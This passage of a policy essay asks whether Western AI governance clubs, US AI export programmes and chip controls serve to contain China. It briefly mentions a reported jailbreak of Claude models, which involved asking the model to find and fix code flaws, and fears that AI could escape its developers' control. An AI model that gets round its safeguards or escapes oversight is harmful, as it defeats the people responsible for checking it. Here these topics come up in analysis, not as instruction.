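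Malta and Saudi Arabia joined GPAI in February 2026. The co-chairs' statement from that month still calls expansion "on the basis of shared values" an important objective (OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co Chairs india summit 2026* (2026)). Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026) mentions that the kingdom had submitted more than 60 policies to the OECD's AI database. But Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, so its admission gives Chinese officials good reason to doubt that membership really depends on human rights.

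China does not appear to have applied to join the partnership, and it has not taken the necessary first step of adhering to the OECD recommendation. If it did, current members might well refuse it for political reasons, but so far the barrier has been the values requirement, which China has not tried to meet.

At a February 2026 meeting in New Delhi, co-chaired by Singapore and South Korea, the partnership described its mission as promoting AI that is human-centric, good for growth and well-being, and "safe, secure and trustworthy" (OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026)). That mission could include work on catastrophic risk, but the partnership did not single it out.

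### The Summit for Democracy

The first Summit for Democracy is the clearest case of political exclusion among the five. President Biden held it online in December 2021 and invited about 110 governments, but not China or Russia. Countries could not apply, and the host chose the guests. The list included Iraq and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so a strict standard of democracy cannot explain it.

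The technology agenda was mostly about surveillance. The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway announced a joint effort to stop exports of technology that governments could use for serious human rights abuses. At the second summit, in March 2023, they published a voluntary code of conduct for these export controls, and about two dozen governments endorsed it. China could lose access to some equipment under the code. The participants justified the controls as a response to repression and did not need to claim a risk of catastrophe.

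The summit did not create a permanent organisation that could keep writing rules. The third meeting, in South Korea in March 2024, was the last of Biden's presidency. The Trump administration did not include the summit in the AI Action Plan's list of problem organisations, probably because it was no longer important enough to criticise.

### The G7's Hiroshima process

G7 leaders began a process on advanced AI at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. That October they published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced systems, both listed in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The voluntary code calls on developers to test their systems before and after release, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

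The G7's code deals with catastrophic risk more directly than the other texts these five groups produced. Under the code, developers should check whether a model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain, whether it can carry out cyberattacks and whether it can copy itself. China could not help write the code because it does not belong to the G7, whose members decide which countries to admit.

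A Chinese critic could ask why governments that feared a global catastrophe would exclude one of the two leading AI powers. Part of the answer is that these governments met China at the British AI safety summit two days after publishing the code. They also had nothing to lose if Chinese companies followed it, since a Chinese model that refuses to help with a biological weapon makes Americans safer. Most of the code aims to reduce risk, judging by whether a government would be pleased to see its rival copy each measure. The code also contains warnings about threats to democratic values, and Beijing would probably have wanted to remove those warnings.

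Japan later gathered a wider group of supporters, which had 49 members at its launch in May 2024, but American interest declined. In June 2025 the G7 leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity", and a month later the US government criticized vague codes of conduct in its Action Plan. The Hiroshima code was still voluntary in 2026, and the United States, its most powerful backer, had turned against codes of that kind.

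### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding treaty among the five groups' texts. It requires governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Hoxtell's study draws on interviews about the negotiations, which makes it unusually good evidence of what Western governments privately wanted.

All 46 member states took part, along with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Japan and Mexico. China, India and Russia were absent. Any non-member that was not already an observer needed the consensus of all the members to take part. American officials saw the talks as a way for like-minded democracies to agree on how democratic governments should and should not use AI. According to one of Hoxtell's interviews, the treaty could also be a tool for competing with rivals such as China.

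China came up most directly in an argument about national security. American negotiators wanted the treaty to cover AI used for security purposes. They aimed to prevent countries that disrespect human rights, such as China, from joining without accepting limits on those uses, and to prevent countries that do respect human rights from using national security as an excuse. The European Commission could not agree because the EU's member states had insisted on keeping security out of the AI Act, and Washington gave way. Article 3 does not require governments to apply the treaty to national security activities, although it states an understanding that these will respect international law, including human rights law.

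The American proposal was a values test written with China in mind, and it is good evidence for claim 2. But it would also have restricted the intelligence agencies of every other country that ratified the treaty, including the United States. A government interested only in holding China back would have looked for a measure that restricted its own agencies less. Dropping the proposal made the treaty easier for an authoritarian state to sign, because such a state can call much of its surveillance national security.

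The other big dispute was about private companies and had nothing to do with China. The EU wanted the treaty to cover private companies by default. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and Britain, would accept binding rules only for governments and companies acting on their behalf, and it worked harder to protect American companies from the rules than to impose them on Chinese companies. Under the compromise, each country must address the risks from private companies but can choose how.

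When negotiators finished the text in March 2024, the Council of Europe called it "a global instrument, open to the world", although it had drafted the text with "like-minded international partners" (statement reposted in Backer, 2024). Hoxtell also writes that any state can become a party. However, according to a Council of Europe treaty office note (2025), a country that neither belongs to the organisation nor helped draft the treaty can join only by invitation, after the treaty has entered into force. The invitation requires the unanimous consent of the parties, so any one party could keep China out permanently.

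For now, nobody can send such an invitation, because the treaty first needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, but only the EU has ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Hoxtell thinks American ratification is highly unlikely under Trump. The legal scholar Mujib Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far mainly lets governments show what they support. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian account of his argument, adds that signatories are already obliged not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

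The treaty is also poorly suited to addressing catastrophic risk. It excludes national defence and most research on unreleased systems, the first areas that people worried about loss of control would want to examine. The preamble encourages governments to consider wider risks and gives health, the environment and employment as examples.

### What kept China out

| Group | Who can join | State in 2026 | What kept China out | Does it address catastrophic risk? |
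|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | OECD members and others that adhere | In use, revised in 2024 | OECD membership at the drafting stage, its own choice since | Barely |
| Global Partnership on AI | Countries that adhere to the OECD text and meet other conditions | 46 members, merged with the OECD's AI work | A values test that it has not tried to pass | Not specifically |
| Summit for Democracy | Governments the host invites | No permanent body | The host's decision | No |
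| G7 Hiroshima process | G7 members write the texts, others can support them | Voluntary code, out of favour in Washington | G7 membership | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention | Members, drafters and states the parties unanimously invite | 21 signatories, one ratification, not in force | Rules on who could negotiate, and later a veto for every party | Hardly |

An open invitation might not have changed much, because a government that wants the United Nations to lead has little reason to ask to join a group of 46 members. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper for an American national laboratory, finds that the US and Chinese governments disagree about how large a role the UN should have and which values AI rules should reflect.

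### Whether democracies should write rules by themselves

Defenders of these groups say that similar countries can agree faster and on more. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* argues that limiting membership to like-minded countries avoids gridlock and diluted recommendations, and that a small agreement can become the basis of a larger one. Its example is the OECD principles, which grew out of G7 meetings in 2016 and 2017 and then became the basis for the G20's. If the G20 had started from scratch, China and the United States might still not have agreed. These groups are not always fast, however. The G7 produced its code in about five months, but the Council of Europe's treaty, which it began preparing in 2019, was still not in force by the autumn of 2026.

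The defenders' best argument is that Chinese negotiators would have had strong reason to resist the treaty's language on surveillance. Its preamble opposes the use of AI for repression, including "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance and censorship practices", and the Chinese government censors the internet and watches its citizens on a very large scale.

But China has already agreed to something similar. In 2021 it joined other members of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in adopting a recommendation on AI ethics under which governments should not use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. China can evidently be persuaded to accept language on surveillance when it is not binding. Binding rules are harder, and the democracies did not do much better with them, since they exempted their own security services.

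The main objection is that these groups expect countries to accept texts they did not draft. Gabriela Ramos, who took the OECD principles to the G20 in 2019 and later oversaw UNESCO's recommendation, makes this point about the Global Partnership in a 2026 column that Prothom Alo published in Bengali. She writes that the partnership is open to everyone but that new members must endorse the OECD principles, which many countries could not take part in writing.

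Ramos's criticism applies more to poorer countries than to China, which had a seat at the G20 and can refuse an invitation without losing much. A small country that needs aid or access to the European market is less able to refuse. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) describes how the African Union is building its own institutions so that it can help design global rules instead of just receiving them. Southeast Asian governments work with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at the same time to avoid depending on one power.

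Most countries join most treaties after others have written them, so it matters whether latecomers can still change anything. The first countries to ratify the Council of Europe's treaty will set the rules of procedure for the conference that interprets it and can propose amendments, so a country that waits for an invitation will again arrive after others have made the important decisions. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, founded in July 2026, faces the same objection from any country that joins after its founders have settled how it works.

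## Exporting American AI and asking partners to choose

A government can set rules abroad by selling technology on its own conditions instead of negotiating a text. President Trump took this approach in July 2025, when he ordered the government to promote exports of the American "AI stack", the chips, data centres, models, software and applications that make up a working AI system. His executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), was meant to ensure that American "AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", to bring allies closer and secure "continued technological dominance".

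The State Department added a coalition of partner governments, Pax Silica, that December. The draft letter of August 2026 was addressed to its members and other countries.

### How a sale becomes a standard

Trump's order requires companies to form a consortium that can supply a buyer with all five layers of an AI system: hardware and cloud services, systems for preparing data, AI models, security, and applications for uses such as health care or farming. In their proposal, the companies name the countries they want to sell to and the federal help they would like. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the White House science office.

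The chosen consortia get priority access to public finance. A group of agencies led by the secretary of state can offer them loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk, and can pay for feasibility studies. In its AI Action Plan, the White House wanted agencies to help with deals that "meet U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", as quoted in *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the American AI policy institute IAPS. If a foreign buyer accepts those terms, its contract will include requirements written in Washington.

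Suppose a health ministry buys an American package for its hospitals. Staff learn to use it, local firms write software for it, and the ministry asks in its next tender for products that work with what it already owns. A Chinese supplier can still bid, but its product has to work with the American system, or its offer has to cover the cost of replacing that system. Through this lock-in, the American standard becomes the local one because leaving it would be expensive, even if no law requires it.

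Lock-in benefits whoever sells first, including Huawei, which is why officials want to hurry. The White House argued in the Action Plan that if America failed to meet foreign demand for AI, buyers would turn to its rivals. The worry has some basis, since Huawei and other Chinese companies have expanded in Europe and Latin America, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*.

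Under Trump's order, the United States would also try to influence other countries' rules more directly. The order tells the State Department to help partner countries develop "pro-innovation" regulation and to analyse foreign technical rules that might hold back American products. American diplomats would therefore be promoting the packages while arguing about the buyer's laws.

Lock-in is probably strongest for hardware, because programs written for Nvidia's chips often need substantial changes to run well on Huawei's. Models are easier to replace, because many applications can switch from one to another with little work. A country that buys American chips could still use them to run Chinese models that are available for download.

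### What Commerce asked for and what it got

Commerce opened its first call for proposals on 1 April 2026, more than eight months after the order. It invited "pre-set" consortia, standing teams that did not yet need a buyer. Officials would then show foreign governments and companies a "menu" of approved packages, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). In the agency's announcement, William Kimmitt, the under secretary in charge of the programme, said he hoped the next generation of AI infrastructure would be "built on American technology, standards, and values".

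The company leading a consortium must be American and have no foreign parent. Commerce presumes a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the value of its hardware comes from the United States. The models must be at least 51% American-owned, although an American company can adapt and support an open-weight model from a friendly country. Commerce will not accept open-weight models from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China. It also bars companies based in those countries, or controlled from them, from joining as members, subcontractors or local partners. Applicants have to disclose any hardware from such companies, which suggests Commerce expects some Chinese components to remain.

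Most of this is ordinary export promotion, since few governments spend public money on selling a competitor's goods. The rule on local partners goes further and would, for example, bar an Indonesian firm with a Chinese majority owner from helping to install an approved package in Indonesia. But Commerce does not ask consortia to stop customers from also buying Chinese systems.

Commerce is also likely to favour proposals that help the United States compete with China. It told applicants that they would generally have a stronger case in markets where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. The programme is therefore meant to take sales from Chinese companies, but they remain free to make a better offer, so on its own it is a form of competition rather than containment.

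The security conditions are looser than Trump's talk of worldwide "governance models" might suggest. Applicants must explain which American cybersecurity standards, "or comparable frameworks appropriate to the target market", they will meet, so a buyer with good rules of its own may be able to keep them.

Companies had submitted 78 applications by the time the window closed on 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department chose the first 33 packages on 16 November, roughly two months later than its own timetable implied, as Stan reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). By then it was calling the scheme the American SI Exports Program. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the administration adopted in place of "artificial intelligence"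 in September, according to Tseng (2026) in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*.

Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, lead the 33 consortia, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. Salesforce's package runs on the company's own cloud system, uses its subsidiary Informatica to manage data, and offers AI agents through a Salesforce platform. A government that built its services on all three layers would find it hard to replace any one of them.

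However, the list Commerce had announced named only sellers. Selected sellers get faster review of export licences, introductions to foreign officials and referrals for federal finance, but Commerce does not guarantee them a licence or a loan. It also planned to open a second track on 30 November for consortia formed around particular deals. These consortia need to supply only the layers the customer wants. This should make sales easier, but a customer who combines American layers with others also depends less on any single supplier.

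Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil warned in June that the programme might merely approve "deals industry would pursue anyway" (Winter-Levy and Tawil, *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, 2026). If they are right, sales under the programme could be high without changing which country's technology anyone uses. Either way, it is too early to cite the programme as evidence for claim 3 of the containment reading, that American rules hold China back.

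A separate agreement with Qatar shows more clearly how a buyer comes to accept American rules. On 23 November, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to the country through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 200,000 of these are for data centres that American companies operate. The agreement sets requirements for physical security, remote access and checks on customers, and an American agency will monitor compliance. Commerce did not present the deal as part of the export programme.

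Gulf companies had already begun to adapt. In February 2026 G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, announced an assurance framework designed for Pax Silica's compliance demands, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). But Washington's leverage in these cases comes more from its power to refuse export licences than from lock-in. Qatar, for example, agreed to American conditions before most of the chips had arrived.

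### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads Pax Silica, a non-binding coalition on AI supply chains. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts seven countries that signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* gives eleven. By August 2026 ITIF's count had reached 25. The EU signed on 25 June, hoping for stronger supply chains and new business for European companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

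Pax Silica does not claim to be a club of democracies, unlike the groups that the Biden administration favoured. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan as members. The *Pax Silica Declaration* describes a partnership based on trust, shared interests and complementary technologies, and does not mention democracy or human rights.

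They do not mention China either, but they promise to address overcapacity, unfair dumping and "non-market practices", which are familiar Western complaints about Chinese industry. They also want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and cooperate to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". The coalition is meant to lead to joint projects and export controls, according to The Straits Times.

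At the launch, the State Department said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies" and did not mean to isolate any one country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). That explanation is credible for minerals. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, according to International Energy Agency data in The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, and it used its control over critical minerals to retaliate in the 2025 tariff war. Countries that then look for other suppliers are protecting themselves, as China does when it tries to make its own chips.

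Pax Silica covers more than minerals. Helberg told the Financial Times that it would shape an American alternative to initiatives such as the UN's Global Digital Compact, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). The compact is a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation among UN members, including China. Helberg objected to its emphasis on "digital sovereignty", which he thought would lead countries to duplicate one another's investments, and preferred "innovation sovereignty".

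Four months earlier, at the AI summit in New Delhi, the White House had itself offered allies "sovereign AI technologies" while rejecting global governance (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The two positions are compatible if sovereignty means that a country controls the American systems it uses at home rather than building its own. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wants the coalition to influence how other countries think about AI policy as well as where they buy gallium.

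That influence is clearest in the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. Thirty-five "countries and regions" attended the second Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25–26 June, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit* (2026), and 35 governments signed the statement. The signatories support regulation that promotes innovation and investment, and they will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack". The statement describes their shared values as "entrepreneurship, innovation, and the rule of law".

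When American officials spoke about AI rules in 2021, they listed human rights and privacy among their values. The new list is easier for the Gulf monarchies to sign and more useful to American companies that want lighter regulation abroad. Washington can now cite a partner's signature when it objects to that partner's AI laws. But the wording is loose enough that a government with strict laws could reply that it supports innovation too.

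Bean defends the Pax Silica coalition in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but reports that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and question why Canada and Mexico are missing. The Atlantic Council complains that the Action Plan treats partners largely as customers or obstacles. Commerce's rules give that complaint some support, because no foreign company can lead a consortium. In exceptional cases, a foreign "national champion" can supply the main hardware or the models, but only for its home country. A French developer, for example, could help to sell an American package in France but could not take the same role in Morocco.

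Pax Silica itself offers partners somewhat more, including access to shared investment projects. Countries that supply minerals or chipmaking machines have more bargaining power than an ordinary customer because Washington needs what they supply.

### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan used its bargaining power to join both sides. It was the first Central Asian country to join Pax Silica, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), and it brought large reserves of critical minerals. Three weeks after its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington, Kazakhstan became a founding member of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

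In Shanghai on 17 July, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev explained why Kazakhstan had joined both Pax Silica, the American AI initiative, and WAICO, the Chinese one. "No country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence," he said, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. RUSI explains that Kazakhstan needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. Kazakhstan was the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories at the time that also belonged to WAICO.

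Reuters reported the State Department's draft letter on 14 August. In it, officials urged the 35 signatories of the June statement to "choose deliberately" and warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". They wrote that signing the Pax Silica declaration was a commitment incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter did not name China, but an American official told Reuters it was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". The official found it hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative to promote a competing one.

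The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that China opposed politicising trade and technology. "Such actions will only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests," a spokesperson said. The complaint is less persuasive because China itself restricted minerals during a trade dispute. It is not wrong, though, since the draft would have made access to a technology partnership depend on a country's diplomatic choices.

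All of this comes from one undated draft and an anonymous official. The State Department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents", and Reuters could not find out when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first. Whether the letter was ever sent remains unclear. Radio Azattyq's *Pax Silica или WAICO* mentions reports that someone had asked Kazakhstan to choose, but in late November The Standard still described the country as straddling both groups. Washington had either not made the demand formally or not yet enforced it.

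If American officials meant what they wrote, the letter would go further than anything in the export programme, because the United States would be punishing a country simply for joining a Chinese organisation. Expelling Kazakhstan could also mean losing a supplier of the minerals that Pax Silica exists to secure. Accepting such a loss to limit a rival's resources fits the strict meaning of containment. The draft is therefore good evidence that some American officials were thinking this way in August 2026, but weaker evidence of settled policy.

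Three months later, on 15 November, the United States took a less confrontational step by signing the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners. The declaration sets out which technologies and infrastructure they intend to protect together. The signatories agreed to form working groups, and the State Department proposed five, including one on "SI security and resilience", according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Kazakhstan did not sign, but neither did the EU or most other members, so its absence is not evidence of a penalty.

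Asked about the declaration, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings", Tseng reported. The charge of ideological division fits the Summit for Democracy better than this coalition, whose ten signatories include two absolute monarchies. Whether the coalition is exclusive depends on whether Washington acts on the draft letter. If members can also join China's organisation, the coalition isn't exclusive in any way that should trouble Beijing.

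### Whether any of this is about catastrophe

Trump's order, the Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement cite prosperity, economic security, reliable supply and American leadership as reasons, and do not mention catastrophic risk. Reuters did not quote any warning of catastrophe from the draft letter either. The San Francisco Declaration defines sensitive technologies as those whose theft or illicit transfer would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage, or economic leverage, so the danger it describes is a rival obtaining technology that works rather than an accident.

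Helberg came closest to the subject in June. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports him saying that the administration was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, but had not decided. A severe cyberattack could count as a catastrophe, but Helberg presented such coordination as a possible exception to his scepticism about international governance, not as a purpose of Pax Silica.

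Some of the conditions could still make the world safer. If a data centre in Qatar has to check who rents its computing power, it may catch a terrorist group as well as a Chinese front company. When Commerce announced the deal, it talked about exports and American leadership and did not make this safety argument. Its selection criteria for the export programme cover cybersecurity and "other risk-mitigation considerations", which could be stretched to include testing models for dangerous capabilities but do not require applicants to do so.

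This part of American policy does not support claim 4, that concern about catastrophe is a pretext, because the officials involved hardly expressed any such concern. It does raise a fair question about priorities, since a government mainly worried about catastrophe would probably require safety tests for the models it promotes abroad and hesitate to discourage its partners from discussing AI with China.

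Some of those partners went ahead with such discussions anyway. Days after signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to hold a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister spoke of working with China on AI in health care and manufacturing.

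## Export controls and safety arguments for staying ahead of China

While Washington urged its partners to buy American AI, it refused to let China buy the chips needed to build the most advanced systems. These export controls fit the strict meaning of containment better than anything else in the dispute, because American companies give up sales so that China will have less computing power. Some of the people most worried about an AI catastrophe also support the controls, because they think a country with a comfortable lead can be careful without falling behind.

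### What the controls restrict

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to send China advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them, and that it would refuse most applications by default. Americans also needed permission to help Chinese factories make such chips.

The Commerce Department at first restricted chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data fast with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange in the versions it sold to China, so a year later Commerce dropped the data-exchange criterion and set its limits by processing power. In December 2024 it also restricted the high-speed memory that AI chips rely on.

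Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, and American export law would not normally apply there. The US Commerce Department extends its controls abroad through the "foreign direct product rule", which requires an American licence for a foreign-made product if its maker used certain American technology, software or machines. For example, TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, uses American machines, so it needs a licence to deliver an AI chip that a Chinese company has designed and ordered, if the chip is powerful enough to fall under the controls. Hardly any advanced chipmaker can do without American tools, so foreign companies have a strong reason to comply. The Netherlands and Japan, which make other essential machines, added their own restrictions in 2023 under American pressure.

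The controls therefore set rules as well as contain China. Washington decides what a Taiwanese factory can sell to a Chinese customer, and it doesn't need consent from Taipei or Beijing.

President Trump has since loosened some of the rules. The case-by-case review that Commerce introduced in January 2026 covers chips such as Nvidia's H200. A month earlier, Trump had said he would allow those sales if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Taking a share of the sales is odd if the chips might bring on a catastrophe or if the aim is to contain a rival. Restrictions on the most advanced chips and on chipmaking equipment were still in place in September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged Washington to keep them, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

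### The reasons officials gave

Three weeks before the first controls, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of competitors in certain key technologies. He said it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

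He worried that competitors would steal American technology and use it against the United States or their own people. He said sanctions had forced the Russian army to use chips from dishwashers, and argued from this that export controls could both prevent transfers of technology and "impose costs on adversaries", weakening their forces over time. In the same speech he took credit for shaping "rules of the road" on technology with the European Union. He presented restraining competitors and writing rules with allies as parts of one strategy, and did not mention AI accidents or loss of control.

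When the Commerce Department issued the rules, it said China could use the chips to build advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to abuse human rights. Weapons of mass destruction could cause a catastrophe, but the department was worried about a government using computers that worked as intended. That is a different danger from a terrorist using a chatbot or from an AI system that nobody can stop.

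Export controls are rules, and Sullivan wanted them to keep competitors as far behind as possible. His remark is therefore some of the best official evidence for claim 2 of the containment reading, that the West wants its rules to disadvantage China, although he was talking about staying ahead rather than writing rules. He did not name China in that passage, but he later spoke of a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership". In an opinion article for CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, Lamb (2022) discussed the speech together with Biden's National Security Strategy, which he said had a "Cold War mentality". Sullivan later denied that the controls were a blockade and said they covered a narrow slice of technology. They do cover few products, but Chinese hospitals and universities that train large models want the same chips as the army.

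### A lead as a safety margin

People who fear an AI catastrophe have another argument for keeping a lead, which Sullivan did not use. They fear that advanced AI could help somebody make a biological weapon or could escape its developers' control, and they think developers need time to find and fix such problems. If two countries are level, whichever stops to test falls behind, so neither stops. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that if the two sides are neck and neck, nothing holds either of them back. But a country that is 18 months ahead can spend six months on testing and still be a year ahead.

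Chips matter to this argument because governments can control them more easily than ideas or talent. Chhabra (2025), a former Biden official who now works for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Early in 2025, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the best American models in some respects at lower cost. Many people took this as a sign that export controls had failed, but Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* called them "even more existentially important" than before.

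Somebody who believes this argument can sincerely want export rules that hold China back, so support for the controls is not evidence for claim 4, that concern about catastrophe is a pretext. The argument does, however, depend on several premises that are open to doubt.

The case for export controls rests partly on the claim that an advantage in chips produces an advantage in models. Huawei will have only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026, according to an analysis cited by Anthropic and reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Yet Chinese models remain close to the frontier. Anthropic attributes this partly to smuggled chips and to Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. If that is right, better enforcement would widen the gap between American and Chinese models, but it might not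 if Chinese engineers have mostly learned to build strong models with less computing power.

The leading country also has to use its lead for safety, and the American government has shown little wish to do so. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington. Trump said a few days later that "whoever wins AI, wins". Neither described a lead as time that could be used for safety. Even a cautious president would have to deal with competition among American companies, which a lead over China does not reduce. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, have more to fear from each other than from a laboratory a year behind.

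If export controls persuade Beijing that it is in a contest for survival, Chinese companies may rush and test their models less, leaving the leading country with a less careful rival. The argument for staying ahead also assumes that the United States is the safer country to have in the lead. Many Americans and Europeans would agree, given the Chinese government's record on surveillance and repression, but that is a judgement about politics rather than about how well American companies test their models.

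From Beijing, export controls look much less like a safety policy. China would have to accept second place to give the United States time to be careful, and nobody has promised that the United States will use the time that way. Sullivan wanted as large a lead as possible, and so does Amodei, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*, but a lead meant to allow time for testing ought to have a rough length. The best defence of leaving it open is that nobody knows how long the safety work will take. That is true, but it leaves China with no idea when the restrictions might end. A Chinese strategist could make the same argument with the countries reversed, and no American official would accept it.

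### The June order on Claude

In June 2026 Washington applied export controls to finished AI models. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for everybody, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department.

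The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that somebody had told the government of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, the company's most powerful cybersecurity model. The company said the technique it had seen amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration, the model had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic added that no safeguard in the industry was perfect, and that applying this standard to everybody would essentially halt new releases.

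Commerce eased the restrictions in stages. It first restored access to Mythos for a reported 100 or so American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June it lifted the remaining restrictions after a review of its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Engadget also mentions earlier reports that Amazon, an Anthropic investor, was among the companies that had warned the government about jailbreaks.

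The order does not fit the containment reading well. It applied to British and Japanese customers as much as to Chinese ones, and Anthropic already refused to serve China or companies with Chinese majority owners. A leading American company lost access to its own best products for more than two weeks. If the reports about the jailbreak are right, officials accepted harm to American business because they were worried about misuse in cyberattacks, which counts against claim 4. But the letter gave no details, so that explanation comes from the company's understanding and press reports.

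Nationality was a poor measure of the danger. An American criminal can jailbreak a model as well as a foreign one, and a Canadian engineer at Anthropic may be the person who fixes the fault. Officials probably based the order on nationality because the law available to them, export law, governs transfers to foreigners and in some cases treats showing technology to a foreigner in California as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as an escalation and warns AI developers that they may need to consider checking their users' nationality. Foreign customers now have a reason to worry about depending on American models, and Chinese suppliers can use that worry to sell their own.

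### The dispute over distillation

A developer can also catch up by distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. This takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch, so it weakens the chip controls.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to TokenFeed's *Anthropic warns Washington win the AI race or lose the ending*. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. In September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers, in a joint advisory, of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of advanced American models, according to The Korea Times.

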